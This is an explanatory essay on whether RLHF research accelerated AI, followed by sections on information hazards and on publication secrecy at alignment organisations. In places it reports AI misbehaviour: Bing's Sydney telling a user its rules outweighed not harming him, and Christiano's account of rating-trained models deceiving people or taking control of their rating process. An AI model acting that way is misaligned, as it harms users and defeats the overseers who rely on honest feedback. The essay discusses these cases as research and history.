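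- A lot of older alignment research would be necessary only if RLHF needed an impractical number of human judgements. Finding out whether it does helps people choose what to work on.
- More ambitious proposals need the same machinery. One is debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
- Researchers who avoid everything that makes AI useful never learn how to put an idea into practice.

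Nearly all of this value comes through later work that RLHF was supposed to make possible. Christiano accepted that if the whole approach of training on human evaluations was impractical, most of the benefits weren't real, which would be "a pretty powerful argument against RLHF". But he did not think anyone had shown that the approach was impractical. Almost all the arguments he had heard applied to systems beyond human level, and nobody knew how far beyond. He also considered it an open empirical question whether models would learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures.

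He had four answers to the charge that RLHF speeds up dangerous AI by making it profitable. First, RLHF was not yet very important to profits, because imitation worked nearly as well, and the more important it became, the more certain other people would be to develop it. Second, safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to accelerate it, so their accidental contribution should be small too. Third, he thought it unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters resist new ones. Fourth, he argued that the delay would create an overhang. Without RLHF, people would underestimate their models for longer and then catch up abruptly. He would much rather see the training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since cheap runs leave more room for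 sudden scaling. He expected these effects to cancel most of the benefit of a delay.

The first and fourth answers are harder to combine than they seem. If RLHF had little commercial effect, avoiding it would have caused little delay and little overhang. If the effect was large, the first answer fails and the defence depends on the fourth, which relies on the same uncertain guesses about later progress as his estimates for agents.

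Some other critics worried less about speed than about RLHF hiding problems, because it removes behaviour that looks bad and leaves behaviour that only looks good. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF or with deliberately weak judges, and that using weak judges produces realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. He also doubted that superficial problems would push companies to find deep solutions, and expected them to try other quick fixes or adopt RLHF later.

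Another commenter preferred models that only predict human text, arguing that training on ratings changes models in ways nobody understands. Christiano said that almost all the changes the commenter described also come from supervised fine-tuning. But he granted that a model trained to imitate a demonstrator won't deliberately do things the demonstrator wouldn't do, whereas a model trained on ratings may find creative and harmful ways to get high ratings.

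In the comments, Christiano said the criticism of his work's usefulness he found most compelling was that most of the follow-up research he had hoped for did not work well on GPT-3 and began to work only on later models, so safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that suit small models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He thought the main argument that the work did actual harm was about safety-minded people helping to train language models at all, which he considered separate from RLHF.

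### Ten billion dollars

The commenter, whom Christiano's later footnote calls Oliver, was "very confused" that anyone could call RLHF unimportant to profits so soon after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He had been arguing for two years that RLHF was removing a barrier to commercial use, and said its defenders had mostly disagreed with him on that point. He recalled that Christiano had thought a large effect unlikely, because otherwise more capabilities researchers would already have been working on RLHF, but said he might be misremembering.

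His best guess was that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano called this "totally unreasonable" and asked him how much he thought was being invested in AI overall.

In reply, Oliver estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion. About $100 billion of this was going into new companies, and most of the rest was spending inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total might vary by about 50% from year to year, and that half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on which products took off. ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of that amount to be responsible for $10 billion, and he thought even 40% would not be crazy for the most successful AI product so far.

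Once he saw how broadly Oliver was defining investment, Christiano said he was probably happy to agree. Ten billion dollars out of $200–500 billion is an increase of 2–5%. Another commenter thought the total was inflated, because if four large companies each invested $50 billion, each would be hiring about 55,000 people, when their existing workforces were only about 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion between them. With a smaller total, $10 billion would be a larger increase and would presumably speed things up more.

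Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Taking everything into account, he thought AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

Oliver's estimate was 8–16 weeks. He thought the extra money would go more directly into building general AI than most AI investment does, and so would shorten timelines three to five times as much per dollar. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives 3–10 weeks. Oliver also expected the money to attract further investment, and he gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between companies. He said the two estimates were not "enormously far away" from each other.

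| | Christiano | Oliver |
|---|---|---|
| Extra AI investment due to ChatGPT | probably accepts 2–5% of the 2023 total | about $10 billion |
| Earlier arrival of powerful AI due to ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| How much of ChatGPT's impact was due to RLHF | little; supervised training would have had a very similar effect | at least half |
| Earlier arrival due to Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | a few days | no estimate |

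The last row comes from a footnote that Christiano added long after the post, partly because readers were interpreting it in very different ways. It covers his work on RLHF and early language models. He made a "wild guess" that this work put him among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten, and had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period. Four years is about 1,460 days, and 0.3% of that is a little over four days, so his two figures agree.

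Oliver believed that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so his estimate for RLHF alone would be at least 4–8 weeks. That is far more than a few days, although ChatGPT's impact is not the same as the impact of Christiano's personal contribution.

Oliver worried even more about the number of companies involved than about the weeks. He thought Microsoft and Google were less careful than the existing AI laboratories and that regulation would be much harder once both were committed to AI. Another commenter argued that very large companies often support rules that burden smaller competitors, and that sudden, disruptive products could make the public want regulation. On that view, some of what Oliver counted as harm might be a benefit.

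### Why the estimates differed

Christiano and Oliver disagreed partly because they gave RLHF different amounts of credit for ChatGPT's success. Christiano mainly credited the product's design as an easy-to-try conversational assistant for ordinary users, at a time when most people had not noticed how good language models had become. Oliver thought imitation alone could not have given OpenAI enough control over the chatbot, especially to keep it from saying controversial things, which he considered the main problem with earlier chatbots.

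Two OpenAI models seemed to offer a test of RLHF's effect. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. A commenter who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year saw a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 and a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another had found 002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT noticeably better on its first day. Neither impression isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI might have changed other parts of the training between the two models. Some researchers would also count 002's training as a form of RLHF, because people had rated the answers it imitated.

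In 2024 John Schulman, who Manke says led the team that developed ChatGPT, gave Dwarkesh Patel an answer that partly supports both sides. He said someone could have got "pretty close" to ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and no reinforcement learning, but one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. It would have taken several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs, a process he said looks a bit more like reinforcement learning. So the alternative Christiano had in mind existed, but it was harder than plain imitation and still relied on a great deal of human feedback.

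They also disagreed about who else would have done the work. Christiano said RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later" and gave Schulman as his example. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Christiano thought he would have built ChatGPT or something equally good anyway. Schulman himself told Patel that GPT-3 prompted the change. Oliver found the example unconvincing because Schulman cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if Christiano had warned him that it would remove a commercial barrier. Christiano doubted this, saying that Schulman wanted to make useful things.

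Oliver wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano had not influenced. He said the only other capabilities laboratory with one was Anthropic, which he did not think should count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also pointed to the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which he put at a year and a half. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which helps his case, but Christiano replied that the underlying models had improved significantly in between. According to TeamDay's summary of a later interview, Schulman thought that, with full hindsight, a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If so, an advance can be feasible for years before anyone makes it, and "sooner or later" may mean a long time.

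The third cause was a general difference in how they explain history. Christiano listed other influences on AI investment, including OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the unexpected success of transformers. He said that if each of them got as much credit as Oliver gave ChatGPT, the total would far exceed the variation there was to explain. He thought that "fundamentals matter more" and that Oliver saw events as more random, and he said they disagreed in the same way about other technologies.

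A commenter pointed out that such credits needn't add up to 100%. If a company couldn't exist without either of its two founders, each founder's counterfactual effect is the whole company. Christiano offered a statistical point in Oliver's favour. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. If AI investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could therefore have effects of $10 billion each, because 100 × 10² = 100². This made Oliver's $10 billion more plausible than Christiano had first suggested.

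### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Users discovered that the chatbot's internal name was Sydney and that it could become hostile. In one example from Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #1* (2023), it told a user who had tweeted its rules that those rules were more important than not harming him.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, suggested an explanation in a comment on *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* (2023), a LessWrong post that collected such conversations. He proposed that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned an early GPT-4 from OpenAI on sample dialogues, without RLHF. He noted that Sydney repeated itself as raw language models do, and that a Microsoft manager's long description of how the company had made the chatbot safe did not mention reinforcement learning. Willison wrote in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different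 from ChatGPT* (2023) that the idea fitted some of his own suspicions.

Oliver took this to the RLHF thread as new evidence. If Branwen was right, Sydney showed what a company gets from the next-best method. Oliver considered the result "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF. Christiano answered that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. He said its repetitions did not appear in text-davinci-002 or in Google's LaMDA from early 2022, neither of which had used RLHF. Oliver accepted that poor data might be the cause, but he was sceptical and offered to bet that Sydney's failures would stay substantially worse than ChatGPT's if Microsoft used only more supervised training.

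Microsoft confirmed part of Branwen's theory in March, that the chatbot ran on GPT-4. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre answers. Branwen treated this as further proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. The report fits the theory but doesn't specify what kind of training was missing. On 1 March a Microsoft manager said that Bing's new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", which is roughly what Oliver had predicted. But Christiano had never denied that companies would use RLHF, so the prediction was consistent with both their views.

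Even if Branwen was entirely right, Sydney was a poor test. It used a newer model than ChatGPT, had less preparation, and was connected to the web, so its prompts could fill up with articles about its own strange behaviour. Any of these differences might have caused the trouble. Microsoft also kept the product running and limited the length of conversations, which is hard to reconcile with the label "unviable". Even a clear result would have settled only whether RLHF was better than imitation, not when somebody else would have developed RLHF or how many weeks its earlier development sped up AI progress.

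A follow-up comment about a year and a half later weakened the comparison further. Users had reported Sydney-like personas in newer models, including Claude 3 Opus, possibly because those models had learned from the published Sydney conversations. RLHF was standard by then, and *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* (2023) had already described it as the central method for fine-tuning the most advanced language models.

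### What hindsight has settled

Christiano was right that developers would adopt RLHF, and Oliver was right that this kind of training would matter a great deal commercially. Schulman told Patel in 2024 that OpenAI had found "a lot of gains" in post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. By then GPT-4's rating in head-to-head comparisons was about a hundred points above that of its first version, which on the usual scale means the newer version would win about 64% of the time. Schulman attributed most of the difference to post-training, but he also credited better data and repeated rounds of feedback, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of RLHF alone. Almeida (2026), in *What's next after RLHF?*, also credits RLHF with helping to make language models useful assistants. He asks what has to replace it as a training target before software can rely on a model's decisions without constant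 supervision, and he focuses more on usefulness than on catastrophe.

Whether RLHF has made AI safer is much less clear. On the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in October 2023, Christiano described how it could go wrong. A model trained to earn high ratings might learn to pursue the rating itself, and then deceive people or take control of the rating process. He thought GPT-4 was about capable enough for researchers to produce weak examples of this with some help. This fits his defence of RLHF as a first step whose failures people could study. The defence therefore depends on how good the follow-up research was, and he had already admitted that much of it took longer to work than he expected.

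Some technical critics left the overall question aside. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* collects the method's weaknesses and states at the start that it will not address the possible negative impact of RLHF research on the world.

Nielsen argued in 2023 that RLHF accelerated AI by making it presentable. In 2025 he moved further from Christiano, arguing that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies, whether or not the AI escapes control. If that is correct, even perfect RLHF would leave the main danger in place, because an AI that does exactly what its users want is also more useful to those who want to do harm. Christiano counted progress towards controllable AI as the main benefit of his work, so the two could agree on every figure in the table and still reach opposite conclusions about whether RLHF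 helped or hurt safety.

The estimate in weeks is no easier to check now than it was in 2023. Oliver had asked for examples of teams that developed RLHF without Christiano's influence. Companies that adopted it after seeing ChatGPT succeed aren't such examples, because their choices don't show what they would have done without ChatGPT.

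## When a warning draws attention to what it warns about

ChatGPT had already made RLHF famous when Christiano and Oliver argued about it, so their argument couldn't make it much better known. But if a respected safety researcher says that an overlooked result in an obscure paper could speed up AI a great deal, a capabilities researcher may take this as a recommendation. Some alignment researchers give this risk as a reason for saying nothing.

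### Information hazards and exfohazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards partly by what gets passed on:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. A capable developer who hears that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest. Showing that something is possible can be enough.
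- An attention hazard comes from pointing at ideas or data that are already public.

A paper that describes a powerful new training method may be an idea hazard. A verdict on that paper is mostly an attention hazard, since the paper is already public. The verdict can also become an idea hazard if the critic explains what the technique would need to work on large models.

On LessWrong, people shortened the term to "infohazard", and some used it for information that harms whoever learns it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the title of a July 2022 post, listed in LessWrong's *Information Hazards* index, to ask people not to use the word for "collectively destructive info". Part of the community now says "exfohazard" for information that harms people other than those who know it. On this view, a way to train models more cheaply would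 be an exfohazard because its inventor might get rich from it, while everybody would share the risk.

### The argument for silence

Bostrom described attention hazards with adversaries in mind. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces "a vast search task", and defenders who discuss their worst weaknesses in public narrow that search. The same argument applies to capabilities researchers, even though they aren't trying to hurt anyone, if they are looking for something that safety researchers would rather they didn't find.

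The concern about drawing attention to a paper starts from the claim that capabilities researchers have far more ideas than they can test. Thousands of papers come out each year, and most get little attention. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who has worked on both alignment and capabilities, doubts that many of the neglected ones are valuable. He thinks capabilities research is closer to an efficient market than alignment research is, because so many more people work on it. Often several doctoral students have already tried a seemingly untested idea without success, but journals and conferences rarely publish failures. If he is right, most overlooked papers have little value, and a warning about one would usually lead readers to an idea that doesn't work.

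Another claim is that a credible warning narrows the search for powerful ideas. Tamsin Leake, who in 2024 asked alignment researchers to stop publishing almost all research on AI, said that labelling an idea as scary still tells people it is powerful. A commenter replied that researchers have learned to ignore high-level ideas unless experiments or highly respected colleagues back them, because there are too many. The commenter thought an idea was worth little and that the value lay in knowing which ideas are correct.

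The commenter meant this as reassurance, but a verdict from the right person supplies the scarce knowledge, so the hazard depends heavily on who is speaking. Another researcher similarly argued that nobody listens when a random person proposes an idea for the next paradigm in AI, even if the idea is right, but people might listen to a prominent scientist giving a conference keynote. By this reasoning, famous researchers should be the most careful about what they say, while students can say almost anything.

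A related objection is that capabilities researchers don't look to safety researchers for ideas, but some do, as shown by H3 and Hyena, the two architectures that drew on Anthropic's interpretability research. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, goes further and credits sustained study of attention mechanisms with "numerous fundamental improvements". But it counts informal analysis by model builders as interpretability, so many of the people it credits may not have been safety researchers. In all these cases people borrowed findings, whereas the argument for silence depends on them acting on warnings. Its supporters don't seem to have pointed to a case where anyone did, though by their own reasoning they would be reluctant to publicize one.

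One researcher thought the people to worry about were pioneers, not the many practitioners who follow whatever is fashionable. If trains were the fastest vehicles in the world, someone trying to build the first rocket would ignore news about trains and search the obscure literature on heat-resistant tiles. This argument persuaded a colleague who had been relying on the idea that nobody cares about alignment theory. It is a good reason to keep a new result private, but a weaker one for withholding a verdict on a published paper, because a pioneer who already knows what to look for will find the paper without help.

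Bostrom thought that discussing an idea can do further harm even after it is public, because discussion makes it more salient. Leake agreed that if a ship has "85% sailed", people should not bring it to 87%. This argument is convincing for a paper with five citations, but much less so for one that a large company is promoting, because a critical comment on a forum adds almost nothing to the attention that paper already has.

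Finally, capabilities researchers have to gain more from the pointer than safety researchers do. Leake thought they would, because there are more of them, they have more funding, and people careful enough to choose alignment are more likely to already have the ideas they need. A commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the difference in numbers. If capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and the two groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up progress there by less than 10%. If safety researchers all stopped publishing and became half as productive as a result, safety research would slow by 50%.

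That calculation is about withholding research. Withholding a verdict on a paper does less harm, since researchers can build on the paper without knowing a colleague's opinion of it. But it still does some harm, because without examples newcomers can't learn what a dangerous result looks like, and people who could prepare a defence don't know that they need one. Bostrom catalogued the ways information can do harm, but left open how common or serious those harms are and how they compare with the benefits.

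### Why silence would have to cover harmless papers

Suppose safety researchers accept the argument and stop commenting on dangerous papers, but go on saying in public that harmless ones are harmless. Imagine 1,000 recent papers, 10 of which would speed up AI considerably if people noticed them. A capabilities researcher who picks one at random has a 1% chance of finding a dangerous one. Each time a safety researcher clears a harmless paper, the list gets shorter, and all 10 dangerous papers stay on it. If safety researchers clear a share *h* of the harmless papers, the chance that a paper left without comment is dangerous is

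10 / (10 + 990(1 − *h*))

| Harmless papers cleared | Papers left without comment | Chance that one of them is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 1% |
| 50% | 505 | 2% |
| 90% | 109 | 9% |
| 99% | about 20 | 50% |
| all | 10 | 100% |

If reviewers publicly clear all but ten of the papers they assess, readers can infer which ten to try, even without a warning. A consistent policy therefore has to withhold good verdicts as well as bad ones. Reviewers' mistakes would make the list less accurate, but not useless.

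The US government met the same problem in 1979, when the Department of Energy tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had assembled most of it from easily available sources, including drawings in an encyclopedia. The department rarely acknowledged that a secret had got out, so when it tried to block the article, people concluded that the article must be at least partly right. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them infers that the idea is worth having.

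The table also shows that this matters little when *h* is low. Safety researchers comment on a tiny fraction of capabilities papers. If they cleared 1% of the harmless ones, the chance that each remaining paper is harmful would rise from 1% to about 1.01%. Silence about a paper is informative only if people would normally have expected a comment, as they would from a formal review board or a researcher who answers whenever somebody asks. If Olah had usually given an opinion on any paper that didn't worry him, his silence when a reader asked about Hyena would have suggested that it worried him.

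This reasoning is a reconstruction of why a careful person might refuse to judge any paper. Nothing suggests that alignment researchers as a group worked it out and adopted it, though some have noticed parts of it. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, wanted to rate results by how far they supplied the missing ingredients of powerful AI, then realised that a list of those ingredients might itself be hazardous. The researcher who used the rocket analogy described an ideal procedure in which someone works out the whole path to general AI, never tells anyone or writes it down, and then knows exactly what not to publish.

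In the discussion of Leake's plea, one researcher who agreed with Leake declined to give examples of things people shouldn't have published, saying that this "would be missing the point". But when somebody asked which alignment research was good to publish, Leake gave a list that included decision theory and work on what goals an AI should have, and suggested that RLHF had backfired. Somebody else immediately questioned whether research on agency was as safe as Leake thought. So even one of the firmest advocates of secrecy judged some research in public. Leake named broad areas and a famous technique rather than obscure papers, so the list was fairly safe as far as attention hazards go, but a policy of consistent silence would still have ruled it out.

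### Attempts to agree on a norm

Kosoy had called in September 2020 for a common policy on which results alignment researchers should publish, what they should do with the rest, and whom they could ask for advice. Organisations might have their own policies, but as far as Kosoy knew, they neither shared nor discussed them. Kosoy offered considerations rather than rules. In Kosoy's view, most results should be public as long as no single group can expect to build safe AI by itself. Secrecy makes more sense near the end of that work, when one group might manage it alone. Kosoy also thought researchers should usually avoid starting work they would have to hide.

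One commenter proposed publishing a result if it helps alignment more, relative to capabilities, than the rest of the world's research will. Kosoy answered that this test is too lenient for someone whose work is usually much better than average by that measure. Such a person should hold back a result that only just passes, because publishing it brings dangerous AI closer and leaves less time for their better work. Another commenter doubted that anyone could write a policy in advance, since new insights are almost by definition unexpected, and suggested discussing each case with a few senior people.

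A third considered it unwise for the safety community to decide what to withhold without consulting other AI researchers. Kosoy disagreed strongly, arguing that most of what those researchers did was harmful and that they were exactly the people to withhold things from. The guidelines were for alignment researchers' own results.

Most of the guidance that followed also didn't cover what a researcher should say about somebody else's paper. In July 2022 Conjecture published its internal policy, observing that very few posts had tried to turn the discussion into rules people could follow. Hobbhahn and Chan's 2023 post on interpretability recommended showing risky findings to a few trusted people first, and listed increasingly public ways to share them, from a private document through LessWrong and a preprint server to a major conference. They also warned that, because a few findings do most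 of the good and most of the harm, someone who has published five minor results without incident has learned very little about what a major one would do.

Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, came closer to judging specific papers. He thought interpretability researchers should stop publishing once their understanding could significantly advance capabilities, a point he expected the field to reach before it made a real difference to safety. But he added that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with openly published capabilities research, long before turning to interpretability. He was judging a whole category of research and named no papers.

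A commenter replying to Soares argued that interpretability is at least as much about building good tools as about finding the one great insight Soares had in mind. Cars, guns and software improved because huge numbers of people used them, complained and made small changes. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could by then easily inspect their own models. The closed community Soares wanted could share an insight, but it could hardly supply the thousands of users a tool needs.

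By October 2023 there was a backlash. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* complained that alignment researchers were so afraid of speeding up AI that they avoided useful topics and hesitated to publish even safety results. The post considered the resulting slowdown minor. It quoted someone from MIRI, where secrecy was the default, who thought the institute had been "overly cautious". A critic found the post exaggerated and wanted people to decide case by case, but admitted that this was "super annoying and stressful" and that it was impossible to know whether the decisions were right.

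The fear of publishing something harmful seems to have weighed most on the people whose work was least likely to cause harm. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* urged researchers to estimate the harm before publishing, although its author conceded that hard numbers were "essentially impossible to conjure". Neel Nanda responded that newcomers wildly overestimate the danger of publishing, become anxious, and are then more likely to leave the field. The author later added a note agreeing with him, saying they had been too new to judge how dangerous any piece of research was, and that their determination never to advance capabilities even slightly had held back their own progress.

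In a 2024 plea, Leake revived the strict position that researchers should share ideas about AI only in private with people they trust. Since no system for doing that existed, Leake suggested keeping the ideas to oneself or finding something else to think about. One commenter called this undignified, because people can't do their best thinking under "conditions of paranoid secrecy", and asked where to draw the line, for example whether it is wrong to work on AI that composes music. Another doubted that private sharing could work, since any group large enough to compete with the AI companies would also be large enough to attract spies. In the longest reply, a commenter asked Leake for examples of alignment research that had advanced capabilities. Expecting Leake to answer that naming them would be dangerous, the commenter argued that naming a few clear cases would prevent more harm than it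 caused, because it would persuade the whole community to publish less. Failing that, Leake could show the examples to a trusted third party.

Replying to another comment, Leake said the aim had been to make people weigh whether to publish, because many did so by default or overestimated the benefits. That is much milder than the original request, and few of the critics would have objected to it.

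### Millidge's criticism

Millidge arrived in the alignment community believing in secrecy and changed his mind after seeing how it worked. In an essay that LessWrong users discussed in December 2023, he accepts that some information is dangerous, and that someone who discovers how to train models a hundred times faster should generally not share the method. He complains that people apply the label "dangerous" far too readily and that nothing ever corrects them.

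Suppose a researcher has an idea that might make models much more capable. Ordinarily, colleagues would point out that somebody tried it years ago, or an experiment would fail. But a researcher who thinks the idea is dangerous doesn't share it or test it, since testing it would be capabilities work. Even searching the literature seems pointless if the idea will never be published. The idea therefore keeps seeming as impressive as it did at first, and after several such experiences the researcher concludes that dangerous ideas are easy to come by. Millidge says that people had often told him of "super infohazardous" ideas, and that when he eventually heard them, they had been in the public literature for years, with mixed results.

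Status makes this worse. Anyone who claims to have a dangerous idea appears brilliant and responsible, and no one can check the claim. Millidge compares this to a market in which nobody can bet against an overpriced asset. Inside organisations, access to secrets becomes a mark of rank, and leaders can defend a decision by saying the reasons are too dangerous to share. He also thinks secrecy rests on a mistaken picture of science, in which a few geniuses solve the problem. Progress in machine learning came from a wide network of contributors, most of whom could not have contributed if knowledge had stayed with the experts of 2012.

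He would let people call something an infohazard only if it meets four conditions:

- Strong evidence shows that it advances capabilities by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
- It works on real systems at scale.
- The machine-learning community doesn't already know about it.
- It has no implications for safety.

Under Millidge's rule, hardly any published capabilities paper would qualify for silence, because a paper with strong results on large models soon becomes widely known. A researcher who declined to judge one would need another reason. His criticism also applies to verdicts on papers, because someone who privately considers a paper dangerous and never says so doesn't find out whether others would have disagreed, or whether the paper led to anything.

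His evidence is personal, and he doesn't count how many secret ideas turned out to be old or useless. The sample is also skewed, because people are more willing to reveal an idea once they suspect it isn't dangerous. But others reported the same thing independently. In the discussion of Leake's plea, one researcher said that people outside the leading laboratories tend to overestimate how new their insights are, and may keep doing so if they are too scared to investigate them.

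### Whether supporters have answered him

Supporters of secrecy have answered parts of this. One objected to the requirement that an idea must already work at scale, arguing that inventing rocket fuel is progress towards rockets, even though the first rocket components don't beat the best aeroplane and a rocket without fuel doesn't fly. This researcher thought the most hazardous AI work was theoretical neuroscience by obscure researchers whose models do nothing impressive yet. If that is true, people who followed Millidge's conditions would let the most important secrets out. A commenter under *The problem with infohazards as a concept* answered the point about lone geniuses by arguing that a few outlying ideas, such as quantum mechanics or information theory, dominate scientific progress whoever has them. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that alignment researchers have such ideas.

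The same defender of secrecy also made a practical argument. If an idea is correct and necessary for general AI, somebody else will eventually publish it, so an alignment researcher can work on something else until then and discuss the idea freely afterwards. If the idea is wrong, the researcher loses nothing by waiting.

Waiting has a downside if Millidge is right about feedback, because a researcher who keeps a wrong idea private never learns that it was wrong and goes on to overrate the next one. The defender said that Millidge's experience had been different, closer to mainstream capabilities research, but did not claim to refute the argument. So the central charge, that secrecy makes people bad judges of danger, still stands. Supporters could test it by listing the ideas and papers they consider dangerous, sealing the list, and opening it some years later to see which had mattered. The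 sealed list would reveal nothing in the meantime, and the test would work just as well for judging other people's papers.

The argument seems to have mostly stopped since then. In August 2026, LessWrong's index of posts on information hazards listed 13 from 2022, 13 from 2023, four each from 2024 and 2025, and none from 2026. The best-received 2025 post links to an introductory video on the subject. The index is incomplete (it omits Leake's plea), and people may have continued the argument under other headings or in private. But the index contains no later reply to Millidge on whether secrecy distorts judgement.

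## What laboratories publish and the reasons they give

Researchers at an AI company or research institute can't decide alone what to say in public. Their employer may withhold a result, delay it, or restrict what staff discuss, and several organisations have published their rules. These rules might partly explain why researchers avoid judging specific papers, and they also affect which papers are published.

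### Two policies from 2018

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing" and make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. It was predicting less openness about capabilities and more about safety. It did not say who would decide what to withhold or how dangerous a result had to be. It also did not mention competition as a reason for secrecy, although it wrote in the same document that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. In 2019, it released its language model GPT-2 in stages.

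MIRI went much further in November 2018, when Soares, then its director, announced in *2018 update: Our new research directions* (Soares, 2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called this "the most extreme reaction we've seen yet" from AI researchers worried about what others might do with their work.

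MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI that people could understand and direct, as an alternative to the way developers train neural networks. Soares could not tell whether success would also make AI more capable, and he compared the possible outcomes to two ideas from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound to show how large the error can be, which makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's ideas turned out like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though it can't itself recognise a picture of a cat, and publishing ideas like that might do harm. Soares thought it very hard to know what might follow from an insight five or ten years later, so he favoured delaying publication, perhaps for a very long time.

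Besides the danger, Soares argued that MIRI's half-finished ideas were of little use to anyone else, that explaining them took time MIRI didn't have, and that people concentrate better without an audience. His most interesting argument was that secrecy helped the researchers think. Many of them, including Soares, found that they shied away from ideas whose effect on capabilities they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Millidge, by contrast, complained that secrecy stops people from finding out whether their ideas are any good. Both could be right if privacy makes it easier to come up with ideas but harder to discard the bad ones.

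MIRI's history partly supports Millidge. In the same announcement, Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that the institute had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It involved no practical engineering, and Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers had no use for it. He accepted that some such fears looked "paranoid or silly" on reflection. Under the new policy, researchers could tell colleagues about an idea first and examine its dangers only if they wanted to publish it.

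He expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get less outside criticism, and give donors less evidence that its work deserved money.

### How MIRI's private research went

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to fail soon. Two years later he reported in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that it had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in the research to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some colleagues still hoped to rescue the research, and others left the institute.

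Soares was judging the research, and he did not blame its failure on secrecy. Ambitious research often fails even when it is published. But he had predicted that MIRI would lose outside criticism, which might have exposed a flaw in the theory or a mistake in the work. Outsiders can't check whether it would have, because most of the work was still private when MIRI gave up on it, and MIRI described its public output as unrepresentative of the whole. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complained that for some research areas nobody knew what the institute had tried or how it had turned out. Without that information, another group could spend years on an approach that had already failed.

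Whether secrecy was worth these drawbacks depended on probabilities that nobody could estimate well. A researcher whose team had discussed the question with Soares explained the worry with a hypothetical inexperienced team that has a small chance *p* of a great success, but whose sharing of ideas carries a fixed 15% chance of a large boost to capabilities, whether or not the project succeeds. If the success would do as much good as the boost would do harm, an open project is worth running only when *p* is above 15%. The researcher added that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance for claims like these. The researcher had wanted their own team's project to become less private as it went on, because by then the team had specific research directions and needed feedback on them.

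In its 2024 strategy, MIRI put policy work and public communication ahead of research, having lost hope that alignment research would succeed in time. People still attributed gaps in its reporting to its earlier policy of keeping research private. During its 2025 fundraiser, a reader asked for costs and working hours, even for projects too dangerous to describe. A MIRI employee replied that the institute had indeed made its research private years earlier for fear of speeding up progress, but that this was not why it published no complete list of outputs and spending.

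### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

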